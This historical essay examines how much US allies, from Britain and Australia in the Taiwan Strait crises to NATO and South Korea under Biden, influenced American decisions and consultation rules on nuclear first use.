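Richard Casey, Australia's external affairs minister, distinguished Taiwan from the offshore islands before the shelling began. At first he worked through Sir Percy Spender, the ambassador in Washington, and kept quiet in public. On 28 January he wrote in his diary that he would not talk "unless it would do more good than harm". In February he said publicly that Australia wanted Chiang's forces to disengage from the islands. Spender told Dulles the same thing on 11 February and added that Canada, Britain and New Zealand held similar views. Dulles thanked him for his clarity but told him that the decision to defend the islands "was entirely ours".

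Australia could withhold its political support and, in a wider war, its troops, but doing so might have lost it the American protection it had only recently obtained. It had been allied with the United States and New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty since 1951, and Casey's officials worried that an attack on American forces in the strait would oblige Australia to respond. Dulles encouraged that worry by reminding Australia and New Zealand that a war over Taiwan would concern them as members of ANZUS.

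The Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, met Dulles in Washington on 14 March and first asked for American help in defending Malaya, which he did not get. He then suggested that Chiang might leave the islands if Australia, Britain, New Zealand and other Commonwealth countries joined in guaranteeing Taiwan. Dulles saw merit in this, but Chiang was unlikely to agree, because he already had an American guarantee and wanted the islands for his return to China. Menzies also warned that the Australian public would fight to defend freedom but not for offshore islands. Dulles knew what the Australians thought, but had good reason to believe that they would not desert him in a larger war.

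New Zealand was a smaller country, but Britain and the United States both wanted it to sponsor the Oracle resolution. Its ministers at first welcomed the role. The Americans and British asked them not to tell Australia, and New Zealand's ambassador in Washington, Leslie Munro, was happy to leave the Australians out for as long as possible. But the external affairs minister, Thomas Macdonald, feared that New Zealand would be exposed if the two larger powers disagreed in public. On 27 January he announced that his government would make no commitment involving it in developments around Taiwan.

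In late March Dulles pressed Munro to present the resolution before the Soviet Union took over the presidency of the Security Council in April. Munro hesitated because he thought New Zealand would have to choose between Britain's position and that of the United States, its "chief bulwark in the Pacific". He had already proposed waiting to see whether tensions would ease by themselves. New Zealand never introduced the resolution. Its reluctance denied Dulles a diplomatic move but did nothing to prevent an atomic strike, and might have made one more likely if diplomacy had been the only alternative.

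### Japan and Canada

Japan had the most to withhold, because American forces used bases on its territory and the Soviet Union could easily attack them. In December 1953, before the crisis, Dulles warned the National Security Council that the Japanese government might restrict the use of those bases if it feared that a war with China would bring Soviet retaliation. This was his own prediction, and neither Jones nor Kelly describes a Japanese protest about the islands in 1954–55. Japan's legal position was also weak. Its 1951 security treaty let the United States use forces stationed there to keep the peace elsewhere in the Far East, and Japan gained a right to prior consultation only in 1960. Until then, its leverage rested mainly on what an angry public might force its government to do. Japanese opposition to the bomb was strong after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the fallout from the Bikini test,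 and many Asians suspected that Americans would use it more readily against them than against white people.

Canada objected publicly and through its diplomats. In *A Difficult Dinner Companion*, Walker (2019) finds that the government spent the early months of the crisis mostly trying to learn what its allies were doing. Its ministers became more worried after the attack on the Tachens in January and wanted to restrain American brinkmanship. Canada could withhold political support and refuse to contribute to any larger war. But Dulles's reassurances quieted the government when he visited Ottawa in March 1955. Walker concludes that Canada had little influence on American policy, though Canadian diplomats later remembered having more.

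Canadian officials remained anxious in private. On 20 April the ambassador in Washington warned Ottawa that the American air force, once unleashed, would be hard to restrict to military targets or to the coast. The next day General Charles Foulkes, who chaired the Canadian Chiefs of Staff, said that a war with China could not be limited to small bombs. Both men guessed well about the American plans, though neither is likely to have known the details.

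### Limits on the bombing of China

The American government was more reassuring in public. On 6 March, after a tour of Asia, Dulles warned Eisenhower that they might need to use "atomic missiles", and Eisenhower agreed. In the following days Dulles spoke publicly of "new and powerful weapons of precision" that could destroy military targets without endangering unrelated civilian centres. Eisenhower then told reporters he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against strictly military targets, "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

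Jones shows that allied opinion had helped to create the policy behind these statements. In November 1953 the Joint Chiefs' planners proposed to answer a new Communist attack in Korea with atomic weapons "in decisive numbers". They wanted to strike targets throughout China as well as in Korea, and to make China incapable of further aggression anywhere in the Far East. Twining, then head of the air force, told General LeMay to start planning similar attacks in case China invaded Taiwan or Indochina, and assured him he would have as many weapons as he needed.

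Radford presented the Korean proposal to the National Security Council on 3 December 1953. He said the Americans would have to strike from Shanghai all the way north. Eisenhower at first agreed, and talked of hitting the Communists wherever it would hurt them most, including Peking. Dulles argued that an all-out war with China would isolate the United States from its allies. He warned that it might lose its bases in Japan, and that some European allies would "run to cover" and seek an accommodation with the Soviet Union. The State Department favoured a full atomic strike in Korea and attacks on troops nearby. Eisenhower then accepted that airfields near the Korean border were a very different target from those in southern China, and he told the chiefs and the State Department to work out a new plan.

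The British and French objections at Bermuda that week strengthened Dulles's case. On 18 December the Joint Chiefs submitted a narrower proposal, under which American bombers would attack military targets in Korea, and those in Manchuria and China that directly supported the Communist campaign or threatened United Nations forces. The council approved it on 8 January 1954 and soon extended it to a Chinese intervention in Indochina. In April the Joint Chiefs told their commanders that any atomic offensive must be "strictly limited" and that they should never plan mass atomic bombing.

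That May, Dulles stated the reason explicitly. To keep its allies, he said, the United States would have to confine its attacks to targets demonstrably connected to Chinese aggression. He did not mean that the allies would reject all atomic strikes. Two months earlier, American intelligence had predicted that they would reluctantly support atomic strikes on North Korea, Manchuria and northern China after a clear act of aggression, if the targets were away from cities.

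LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, believed that limiting an atomic offensive made little military sense and that planners should choose targets by how much hitting them would damage the enemy's capacity to make war. The Joint Chiefs divided a possible war into three phases. In the first two, regional commanders would choose targets connected with the fighting. In the third, Strategic Air Command would conduct an "enlarged atomic offensive" to reduce China's ability to continue the war. The chiefs insisted that this offensive also be limited, but LeMay could read their instructions as permission to bomb much of Chinese industry.

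The resulting target list, which Ridgway examined in July 1954, contained at least 99 "industrial complexes", many of them in or near large cities. Peking ranked first, and Shanghai, with 37 separate targets, ranked third. Ridgway wanted to remove 42 complexes from the list, including both cities, though he would have kept a railway yard outside Peking. Jones estimates that carrying out the plan would have meant hundreds of nuclear explosions and millions of civilian casualties. He finds no real evidence that the military made much progress during the 1950s in bringing such plans into line with the council's policy.

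The Joint Chiefs told LeMay in December 1954 to use fewer weapons because they feared that a campaign against China would consume bombs needed for a war with the Soviet Union. Fear of Soviet intervention had also helped to justify the geographical limits, so allied opinion does not explain all of the restraint in the guidance.

Even so, this is the clearest case in the decade of allied opinion changing American nuclear plans. The allies had not seen the plans, but Dulles based an argument on their likely reactions, and Eisenhower accepted it. The change affected the Joint Chiefs' orders and the first phases of a war, but it did not reliably extend to the bombers that would have done most of the damage. An ally that had won a promise of limited strikes might therefore have discovered, once a war went badly, that Strategic Air Command had prepared for larger ones.

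After Dulles's remarks about the precision of nuclear weapons, his adviser on atomic affairs, Gerard Smith, told him that even small weapons used on airfields would spread fallout over nearby towns, and that the air force planned to use much larger ones. Dulles seems not to have understood this when he made the remarks. Eisenhower kept the final decision on nuclear use. In March 1955 he reaffirmed an order requiring the president to consider, before using nuclear weapons in a limited war, whether doing so would widen the fighting, "lose the support of allies" or expose them to destruction.

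He did not have to make that judgment over Quemoy in 1955. On 23 April the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, announced that China did not want a war with the United States and was willing to negotiate. Ambassadors from the two countries began talks in August. The allies had wanted such talks, but Kulacki's evidence suggests that Zhou was following a Chinese plan to draw the Americans into negotiations.

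### Chiang, Rhee and the rockets in South Korea

Allied pressure sometimes worked against restraint. Chiang wanted the United States to help him return to the mainland, and his forces used the islands to raid the coast and shipping. Washington could not simply order him to stop, because it had encouraged the raids in 1953 and depended on his government to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands. The treaty of December 1954 required him to consult the United States before attacking the mainland, but it did not make him reduce his garrisons on the islands.

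Chiang's weakness gave him leverage because he could say that a retreat from the islands would destroy his government. American officials believed him enough to make concessions for his cooperation, including the promise about Quemoy and Matsu in January 1955. Eisenhower told the British in 1958 that he had offered Chiang amphibious forces if he would evacuate the islands, but that Chiang always replied that he would have to go too. Britain and Australia were asking Eisenhower to force an evacuation that he had failed to persuade Chiang to accept.

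Kulacki writes that Eisenhower sought and obtained Chiang's consent to use nuclear weapons. An ally's right of consent restrains a stronger state only if the ally might refuse, and Chiang was the least likely to refuse because he had the most to gain from American intervention.

Syngman Rhee went further in public. Addressing Congress in July 1954, a year after the Korean armistice, he called for a new war against Communist China, in which South Korean and Nationalist armies would fight with American air and naval support. Congress and Eisenhower ignored the proposal. Rhee could threaten to act alone, as he had in 1953 when he released prisoners of war, but he could not make the Americans supply the aircraft and fuel for a march north. They did later give South Korea weapons that its neighbours feared.

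The Korean armistice prohibited both sides from bringing in new kinds of weapons. By 1957 the Pentagon wanted to send Honest John rockets and 280-millimetre guns, both able to fire atomic warheads. It accused the Communists of breaking the same rule. American officials also hoped that more powerful weapons would make it possible to spend less on South Korea's large army. Dulles warned that Japan would react badly to atomic-capable weapons in South Korea, and he wanted evidence of Communist violations that would persuade other governments.

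The objections did not stop the deployment. On 21 June 1957 the United Nations Command announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the restriction on new weapons. In January 1958 the United States deployed the rockets and guns to South Korea, together with nuclear warheads. About a year later it added Matador cruise missiles, which had a much longer range.

Dulles had again cited allied opinion as a reason for caution, and this time he lost. The Japanese had no authority over weapons in Korea and could have retaliated only by making trouble over the American bases in Japan. Rhee, whose country would host the weapons, welcomed them. Allied opinion was also easier to disregard because the weapons were being stationed in peacetime, and no one expected this to start a war at once.

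### Quemoy again, August and September 1958

By the summer of 1958 Chiang had about 100,000 troops on the offshore islands. An American admiral told Eisenhower that Chiang had put them there deliberately and had in effect made Taiwan a hostage. Dulles thought the islands had become so closely tied to Taiwan that an attack on them would be an attack on Taiwan. Eisenhower disagreed, and told his advisers in August that the islands had no strategic value and that the only reason to become involved was to sustain Nationalist morale.

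The military prepared for atomic war anyway. In mid-August, before the main bombardment, Twining explained that American aircraft would begin by dropping 10- to 15-kiloton bombs on selected airfields near Amoy, the mainland port opposite Quemoy, according to History News Network's *Eisenhower Advisers Discussed Using Nuclear Weapons in China*. The largest of these bombs would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Five B-47s able to carry nuclear weapons went on alert on Guam, as Unredacted's *Document Friday This Would Be the Signal for General Nuclear War* (2010) recounts. A State Department memorandum of 13 August described step by step how a fight over Quemoy could become a general nuclear war with the Soviet Union.

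Communist guns began a heavy bombardment of Quemoy on 23 August. Within days Twining sent Eisenhower draft orders that mentioned atomic strikes. Eisenhower insisted that the question come back to him first, and at a meeting on 29 August the White House removed the reference. The Joint Chiefs then told their Pacific commander that they did not expect to use atomic weapons even if the Communists assaulted the islands. The commander could not use them without specific authority from the president.

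The chiefs still thought they would eventually need nuclear weapons, and they discussed the problem with Dulles on 2 September. Twining wanted to strike coastal airfields first, with airbursts that he said would cause virtually no fallout. If that failed, the Americans might have to bomb targets as far north as Shanghai and accept that the Communists would probably reply with nuclear attacks on Taiwan and Okinawa.

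Dulles said the American ambassador in Tokyo had warned that the Japanese government might have to demand that American forces leave if the United States used nuclear weapons first in defence of the islands. This was a far more serious threat than losing a vote at the United Nations, though it was an American's account of what the Japanese might do. Dulles then asked whether it made sense for the United States to rely on nuclear weapons at all if the expected hostility, particularly among allies, would prevent their use except in Europe or in reply to a Soviet attack.

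The question was awkward for him because he had earlier campaigned against the taboo on the bomb. The administration had since cut its ground forces because it planned to depend on nuclear weapons. If allied opinion ruled out using those weapons in Asia, the cuts had left the United States with fewer forces it could use there.

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, replied that the United States was in a war of nerves and that Communists had inspired the opposition in Japan. He thought the opposition came from left-wing labour groups and did not reflect the views of the Japanese government, which would eventually see that American action was in its interest. He said the United States should hold on with conventional weapons for as long as possible but must then be ready to use nuclear ones, or it would lose the whole world. Accounts differ over whether he thought this would take three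 years or ten.

Like Walter Bedell Smith in 1953, Burke expected allies to forgive the Americans, but the Japanese would have had to do so while at risk of Soviet retaliation. Dulles did not reject Burke's argument. The men agreed that they would not need authority to use atomic weapons at the start of a major attack but would eventually need it against a determined enemy.

Two days later Gerard Smith, now head of policy planning at the State Department, told Dulles that the chiefs had treated the political consequences too lightly. He feared that a nuclear attack might push Japan, the Philippines and other Asian countries towards neutralism and eventually an accommodation with Peking. He thought that if the Americans could not defend the islands with conventional weapons, they should persuade Chiang to leave.

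The bases in Japan and the Philippines mattered more to the long-term American position in Asia than to the first atomic strike. The navy supplied and repaired its ships at ports in both countries, and the air force had large airfields in each. Losing them would have made a long war much harder to sustain. For a few quick strikes, however, the United States could use aircraft carriers or its aircraft on Guam, an American territory, and Okinawa, which it governed and where it had kept nuclear weapons since the end of 1954. Japan and the Philippines could therefore have badly weakened the American position in Asia in response to a nuclear strike, but they probably could not have prevented one.

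On 6 September Eisenhower considered how much authority to delegate to the Joint Chiefs. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that they wanted emergency power to approve American air support for Nationalist attacks on the mainland in case of a major landing. Eisenhower changed the proposal so that only he could order American air attacks there, and approved the rest. He gave the practical reason that the chiefs did not expect to need American aircraft unless Communist air forces attacked in mass, and that he would have time to decide. The same day he accepted Zhou's offer to resume talks. He had already approved naval escorts for the ships supplying Quemoy.

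Eisenhower was also losing patience with Chiang. The State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* records that around the start of September he expressed annoyance at what he considered Chiang's "pressure to get us involved". Dulles made some of this public at a press conference on 30 September. According to the State Department, he said Washington had not thought it "sound" to put so many troops on the islands, but had acquiesced.

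The British had less to complain about than in 1955. Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, publicly supported Eisenhower against China's use of force, while his foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, privately argued for restraint. When Lloyd met Eisenhower on 21 September, he asked several times what military action the Americans would take. Eisenhower finally said that using nuclear weapons merely against the guns shelling Quemoy was out of the question. He would keep them for "the big thing", because using them meant crossing "a completely different line". He added that this was his personal view, that his service chiefs might advise otherwise, and that an attack on the American fleet would change matters. Lloyd said he was very much relieved, and Eisenhower thanked him for Britain's support.

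Lloyd had enough influence to question the president at length and get a straight answer, but there is little sign that he changed Eisenhower's mind. The order to leave atomic strikes out of the instructions was already more than three weeks old, and it came before Dulles told the chiefs about the warning from Tokyo. Eisenhower also had other reasons for caution. He doubted the value of the islands and told Lloyd that American public opinion was not behind him. Two days earlier, Khrushchev had written that a nuclear attack on China would bring an immediate response with the same weapons.

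The convoys succeeded without an atomic strike. American warships escorted the Nationalists' supply vessels, which began to get through the bombardment, and in early October the Chinese government suspended its shelling. Later that month Chiang promised not to rely mainly on force to recover the mainland, but he kept the islands and the soldiers on them.

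## Consultation rules and allied demands for nuclear protection, 1957 to today

In April 1958, Dulles told the Pentagon's civilian and military leaders that the United States could perhaps hold its NATO allies to massive retaliation for another year or two, but not much longer. Massive retaliation was his own doctrine, the threat to answer Communist aggression with an all-out nuclear strike. He thought it had worked well, but the Soviet Union now had a large arsenal too, and the allies were beginning to doubt that an American president would bring about his own country's destruction because of an attack on theirs. Dulles shared their doubt. He did not believe the president would order the bombing of the Soviet Union unless the Soviets launched a clear-cut, all-out attack on Europe.

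During the Asian crises the allies had mostly complained that the Americans might use the bomb too readily, but now they also worried that the Americans might not use it at all. Dulles and General Twining both cited allied confidence in support of their strategies, which differed. Dulles wanted smaller nuclear weapons that could defend one area without starting a world war, and a policy that the public in allied countries would accept. Twining replied that only the threat of massive retaliation could save Turkey, and that moving away from it might itself lose the alliance.

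In May 1958 Richard Breithut, a State Department official, tried to explain why Britain wanted new talks about the bomb. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the British feared that the United States "might not come to its defense in time", or might drag Britain into a war that Washington had started. A consultation rule could ease one fear only by worsening the other, since an ally with time to object to a strike might also delay one made on its behalf.

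On 12 December 1957, Dulles told the National Security Council (1957) that consultation would be one of the hardest issues at the meeting of NATO's heads of government in Paris a few days later. He was willing to share more information about American policy, but not to accept a duty to consult before acting. He expected Khrushchev to test American resolve in various places, and thought the United States must be able to respond almost instantly. He added that other members had their own exceptions, such as France, which did not want NATO to discuss Algeria.

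### The Murphy–Dean procedure, 1958

Britain already had the 1952 wording on "joint decision", but no procedure for reaching such a decision. *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) finds that the British government needed to draw up its own rules for nuclear retaliation and was under pressure in Parliament to reach an agreement with the Americans. Britain had also agreed in February 1958 to take American Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from England. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower in April, and Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, finished the procedure by 7 June.

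Murphy and Dean's *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) provided that the two leaders would "speak personally with each other" and decide together whether to commit nuclear forces from Britain. This covered Strategic Air Command's units there, the Thor missiles, and British bombers carrying American weapons, but not American forces elsewhere. The United States also kept the right to move its aircraft to bases outside Britain, so it could avoid a British refusal to let its bombers be used.

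Murphy and Dean planned for two kinds of warning. If intelligence showed that an attack was likely soon, the leaders would have time to confer before any aircraft left. If radar showed an attack under way, the head of Strategic Air Command could launch his alert bombers at once, but they could not fly past a specified line without further orders. The British planned to do the same. According to the British Embassy's *Aide Memoire* (1958), the Chief of the Air Staff would act first, then tell the prime minister what he had done and when the aircraft would reach the line. The prime minister would then speak to the president about whether to send the bombers, which might already be in the air, past the line to attack.

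In this report's terms, Britain had a right of consent over forces on its soil, which weakened to consultation when time was short. The National Security Archive concludes that Washington never accepted a British veto when it judged that a sudden attack required fast retaliation, even by forces based in Britain. The Thor missiles were an exception in practice. Launching one required two keys, one held by each country, so a British officer could prevent a launch by withholding his key, regardless of the president's view of the agreement.

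Submarine-launched missiles soon reduced Britain's power to refuse American nuclear use, because the submarines needed a Scottish harbour between patrols but could fire without one. In 1960 Macmillan agreed to let American submarines carrying Polaris missiles use Holy Loch in Scotland, and he asked for a joint decision on any launch within 100 miles of Britain. Eisenhower agreed to require British consent only for launches inside British territorial waters. For launches beyond them, he offered to take "every possible step to consult with Britain and other allies" in an emergency.

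The British also wanted to keep some freedom, so when Kennedy renewed the understandings in February 1961, they had him exclude Bomber Command aircraft carrying British-made weapons from the joint decision. Later presidents and prime ministers renewed the terms whenever either office changed hands, at least until 1974, and kept them secret from the rest of NATO.

### Japan's right of prior consultation, 1960

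During the Quemoy crisis of 1958, Japan had no agreement requiring the United States to consult it. In January 1960 the two governments signed a revised security treaty and exchanged notes in which the United States agreed to consult Japan before making major changes in the deployment or equipment of its forces there, or using Japanese bases for combat other than the defence of Japan. Both governments understood "equipment" to cover the introduction of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower also assured the prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, that the United States had no intention of acting against Japan's wishes on these matters. Publicly, Japan had a right to be consulted, and Eisenhower's assurance made this look like a right of consent.

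The secret terms reversed much of this. In a confidential record of discussion, the two governments agreed that prior consultation would not affect existing procedures for the entry of American ships and aircraft. The Americans took this to mean that warships carrying nuclear weapons could call at Japanese ports without prior consultation. In a second secret document, the Japanese agreed that American forces could fight from bases in Japan immediately if Communist forces attacked the United Nations Command in Korea. Scholars appointed by the Japanese foreign ministry confirmed the second agreement in 2010. They described the understanding on ships as tacit, because the two governments had at first read the text differently and later chose not to resolve the difference.

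Japan therefore gave up in advance its right to be consulted about the nearby war most likely to begin suddenly. Elsewhere, the National Security Archive notes, the United States kept broad freedom to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, although it would have to ask before deploying them on Japanese territory. Japanese ministers accepted these terms partly because they could not defend them in public. If the government had admitted letting nuclear-armed ships into Yokosuka, it would have angered the voters whose opposition had given it leverage.

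### The Athens guidelines, 1962

The other NATO members had less say over nuclear use than Britain. By May 1962 the United States had about 5,000 nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. Agreements gave Italy and some other host countries a veto over weapons on their soil, but NATO's American commander in Europe could in practice have used the weapons in an emergency.

*Nuclear Arms* (1962), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, said that European governments wanted some control over the American nuclear weapons committed to NATO and guarantees that the United States would not reduce those weapons on its own. When NATO ministers met in Athens that spring, they did more about the guarantees. In their communiqué, they welcomed an American promise to keep the necessary weapons available, but agreed only to "exchange information" about the role of those weapons (NATO, 1962). Harold Watkinson, the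 British defence minister, told the Commons that the Athens meeting would assure the non-nuclear allies that the weapons they depended on would be there (Hansard, 1962).

The guidelines, which the ministers kept secret, went somewhat further. According to the National Security Archive's summary, whether allies would be consulted depended on the kind of attack. Nobody expected consultation to be possible after an unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack on Western Europe, but the Americans and British would consult their allies after a conventional attack or a smaller nuclear one. The two governments also said they intended to consult before using nuclear weapons "anywhere in the world", if time permitted. This was the first undertaking to all of NATO that extended to Asia, and it came four years after the last crisis in which the allies had wanted one.

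The promise was only to consult, and the government that wanted to use the weapon would decide whether there was time to do so. A week and a half after Athens, a member of Parliament asked Watkinson whether consultation "as far as it is possible" amounted to a joint decision. Watkinson distinguished the general question of nuclear weapons from Britain's special agreement with the United States, which he said was a matter for joint decision (Hansard, 1962).

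### Cuba, October 1962

Five months later Kennedy had time to consult the allies. He learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he debated what to do with a small circle of advisers for six days before announcing a naval blockade. He sent word to Macmillan late on 21 October. On the 22nd he sent Dean Acheson, by then a private citizen, to see Charles de Gaulle in Paris. De Gaulle asked whether Acheson had come to consult or to inform him. Acheson said to inform, and de Gaulle promised his support anyway. The NATO Council learned of the blockade that evening, shortly before Kennedy announced it on television. Jeffrey Michaels's *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of how NATO would have decided on nuclear use, treats the crisis as an important example of consultation that did not happen.

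Kennedy had not strictly broken the Athens guidelines, which covered the use of nuclear weapons, not blockades. But the blockade might have led to nuclear war within days, and Europeans would have been among the first to suffer. Kennedy had ample time to consult the allies, but he kept quiet to prevent leaks and give himself room to think.

Macmillan had more access to Kennedy than any other allied leader. Kennedy telephoned him almost every night, and the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, was a close friend of the president. In his memoir, Robert Kennedy credits Ormsby-Gore with persuading the president to move the blockade line nearer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, though historians dispute whether the line actually moved. Macmillan also offered to immobilise the Thor missiles in England as part of a settlement. The president said he would consider the offer but did not take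 it up.

Allies had a little more effect on their own forces. By his own account, Macmillan persuaded NATO's commander in Europe not to begin a formal mobilisation, which he thought might look like preparation for war. In Canada, Prime Minister John Diefenbaker waited two days before approving an alert of the country's air defences, but his defence minister had quietly carried out most of the measures without him. Neither prime minister delayed Strategic Air Command, which went to the highest alert in its history on 24 October.

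As part of the settlement, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador on 27 October that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Turkish government had wanted to keep the missiles and did not know about the assurance. President Kennedy's advisers had worried a good deal that NATO would see such a trade as a betrayal. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen gives allied interests much more weight in the outcome than this account does, but the president still made the trade, and concern about the allies led him to hide it from them.

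### The Nuclear Planning Group and the West German arrangement

In the early 1960s the Americans proposed a fleet of missile ships that NATO members would own and crew together, but it never sailed. In May 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested that ministers study ways of taking part in planning instead. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), a collection of documents from its archives, follows the change from sharing control of the weapons to consulting about policy. In December 1966 ministers created a committee open to all members and, under it, a seven-member Nuclear Planning Group to do the detailed work. The group first met in Washington in April 1967, with West Germany, Italy and Turkey among its members.

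The group gave European defence ministers information they had lacked and a regular chance to argue about plans before a war, but no power to decide. Michaels writes that its remit was peacetime policy and that officials did not expect it to play a substantive part once fighting began. When its Canadian and European members proposed firmer procedures in late 1968, the American ambassador to NATO, Harlan Cleveland, told them that "consultation is Presidential business". He said their advice was welcome but the nuclear powers would decide.

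West Germany sought stronger terms on its own. The country could not have survived the use of all the nuclear weapons stationed on its soil, and in late 1967 its government asked for a right of consent over any limited, or "selective", use of them. By September 1968 it had a right of consultation and plans for a hot line, but no say over a general nuclear release. Washington kept this arrangement secret from the British, and its arrangement with Britain secret from the Germans, until Helmut Schmidt, the German defence minister, mentioned the German one to his British counterpart.

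In the earlier disputes over Asia, allies had mainly worried that America would use nuclear weapons. West Germany shared that worry, because the first weapons might fall on German towns, but it also wanted the American threat to be believable enough to deter a Soviet invasion. Michaels describes a veto over American use as both good and bad for Europeans, because it could prevent an American mistake but would also weaken the threat that protected them. He notes that giving all fifteen NATO members a say in using the weapons also meant giving each a way to block their use. NATO mostly dealt with this by leaving the consultation process vague, which avoided a quarrel in peacetime but would probably have caused one in war.

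Some allies preferred not to have a say in nuclear decisions. In the mid-1950s, Danish officials worried that if voters knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision, they would press the government to block it. A right to be consulted also makes an ally partly responsible for the result.

### Why allies defended first use

A no-first-use policy is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them first. A sole-purpose declaration is a similar statement that the weapons exist only to deter or respond to a nuclear attack. Either would have given Attlee or Eden much of what he wanted in Asia. But most governments in Europe opposed the idea, because Soviet conventional forces outnumbered NATO's and the possibility of an American nuclear response was meant to deter an invasion.

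The argument became public in 1982, when four former American officials, including McNamara and Gerard Smith, proposed no first use in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Smith had earlier warned Dulles against relying on nuclear weapons over Quemoy. Four West Germans, including a former defence minister and a retired general, replied that summer that this pledge would free Moscow from its gravest risk and so make a conventional war in Europe more likely. For West Germany, which would be the battlefield, such a war would be a catastrophe even without nuclear weapons.

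This did not mean that Germans wanted anyone to carry out the threat. The Federation of American Scientists judged in 1986 that the United States and Britain might be willing to use small nuclear weapons to keep a war confined to the battlefield, but that West Germany was unlikely to cooperate. An ally can, without contradiction, defend the option of first use in peacetime and plan to resist it in a war, but if an enemy expects that resistance, the threat loses some of its value. NATO still combines the two positions. *NATO as a Nuclear Alliance* (2017) describes the nuclear forces of the United States, Britain and France as the "supreme guarantee" of the allies' security, and the circumstances in which NATO might use such weapons as "extremely remote".

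### Lobbying Obama and Biden

Barack Obama considered a no-first-use declaration in the summer of 2016. The *Washington Post* reported that August that Japan, South Korea, Britain and France had all objected in private. According to the newspaper, the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, told the American commander in the Pacific that the change would weaken deterrence of North Korea. Abe later denied having said so. Obama's secretaries of state, defence and energy also opposed the declaration, and John Kerry, the secretary of state, cited its effect on Japan and South Korea. Obama dropped the idea. The allies strengthened the case against the declaration, but Obama would have had to overrule three of his own cabinet secretaries even if the allies had not objected.

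Joe Biden's presidency was a clearer test of allied influence. Before his election, he had written that the sole purpose of the American arsenal should be to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate for one, and that he would consult allies about putting this into practice. In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that his administration had sent allies a questionnaire and that their replies were overwhelmingly negative. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Australia were among those lobbying against a change. By March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Biden had decided to keep the option of using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks in extreme circumstances. In the Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Defense Department wrote that both no first use and sole purpose carried unacceptable risk, partly because some allies were especially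 vulnerable to non-nuclear attack, but it kept sole purpose as a goal.

In this case a president stated a preference, asked his allies, heard their objections and gave way, a more direct sequence than any in the crises of the 1950s. The war in Ukraine and opposition in the Pentagon also mattered, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of the lobbying. The allies' request was also easier to grant than Attlee's. They wanted the president to keep his freedom of action, as his military advisers did, and this required no change in a war plan. Japan and South Korea also had leverage they rarely needed to mention, because they could build their own nuclear weapons if they stopped trusting American ones, and Washington had spent decades trying to prevent that.

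### Allied positions since 2023

South Korea used this kind of leverage more openly. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might acquire nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat worsened. That April, in the Washington Declaration, Biden agreed to a Nuclear Consultative Group and promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any nuclear use on the Korean peninsula. Yoon reaffirmed that South Korea would not build a bomb. Like the similar promise Eisenhower made about Polaris in 1960, Biden's gives the ally a right to be consulted only if there is time.

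NATO now describes a stronger rule than it had in 1967 for the American bombs in Europe that allied aircraft would carry. A mission needs explicit political approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The rule in effect requires allied consent to use this small part of the arsenal, but it gives the allies no control over American missiles and bombers outside the arrangement.

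European governments have worried more about whether the United States would defend them at all. Kamp's *Lessons from the Cold War* (2025) describes a debate about whether the American nuclear umbrella remained credible after Donald Trump returned to office. He thinks NATO has neglected the political and strategic basis for using nuclear weapons, on which it had agreed guidelines and consultation rules during the Cold War. In July 2025 Britain and France declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which remain under separate national control. This could supplement the American guarantee to other Europeans, but could hardly replace it.

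It is less certain how individual allies would answer a new no-first-use proposal in late 2026. Their last well-documented answers date from 2021, when they broadly trusted the United States to defend them. Governments that now doubt the American guarantee have more reason to oppose any further limit on it, but also more reason to want a say in how a president they trust less might use nuclear weapons.

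## Did dependence on allies prevent nuclear use?

No American president ordered an atomic strike between 1950 and 1958, so there was no order for an ally to stop. Allies could only have affected what came before an order: the plans officials adopted, the targets they chose and their willingness to fight at all. Scholars who have studied the secret papers agree on much of what happened, but they differ widely on how much credit the allies deserve.

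### What scholars concluded

Jones makes the most direct case for allied influence, arguing that British views could restrain Washington because it would need allied support in a general war. An atomic strike in Korea or China might bring in the Soviet Union, and the United States would then have to fight from airfields in England and hold the European alliance together. A president who expected to need Britain in that larger war had reason not to alienate it over the smaller one. The best evidence, from Jones's earlier study of American plans against China, is that Eisenhower accepted narrower limits on bombing in December 1953 after Dulles warned that he would lose allies and bases if he launched an all-out attack.

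Having the "capacity" to restrain Washington does not mean that Britain succeeded in any particular crisis. The argument also depends on American fear of Soviet intervention, because a president who was confident that Moscow would stay out of an Asian war had less reason to worry about English airfields.

In his 1995 book on European influence over American foreign policy, Thomas Risse-Kappen argues instead that democracies come to see consultation as an obligation to each other, which gives weaker allies more influence than their power alone would predict. Officials in different capitals also form coalitions, so allies have supporters for their views inside the American government. His main cases include the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis.

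A dispute at the United Nations in late 1952 fits his account well. According to Barnes's *Ending the Korean War*, India proposed that a commission of neutral states take charge of prisoners who refused to go home. Acheson wanted the allies to back an American resolution instead. Britain, Canada and most of the other co-sponsors refused to drop the Indian plan, partly because they wanted a settlement before Eisenhower took office. Acheson complained to Truman that the allies had "grave apprehensions about what the new administration may do". He got permission to break with them but never used it, and the General Assembly adopted the Indian resolution on 3 December.

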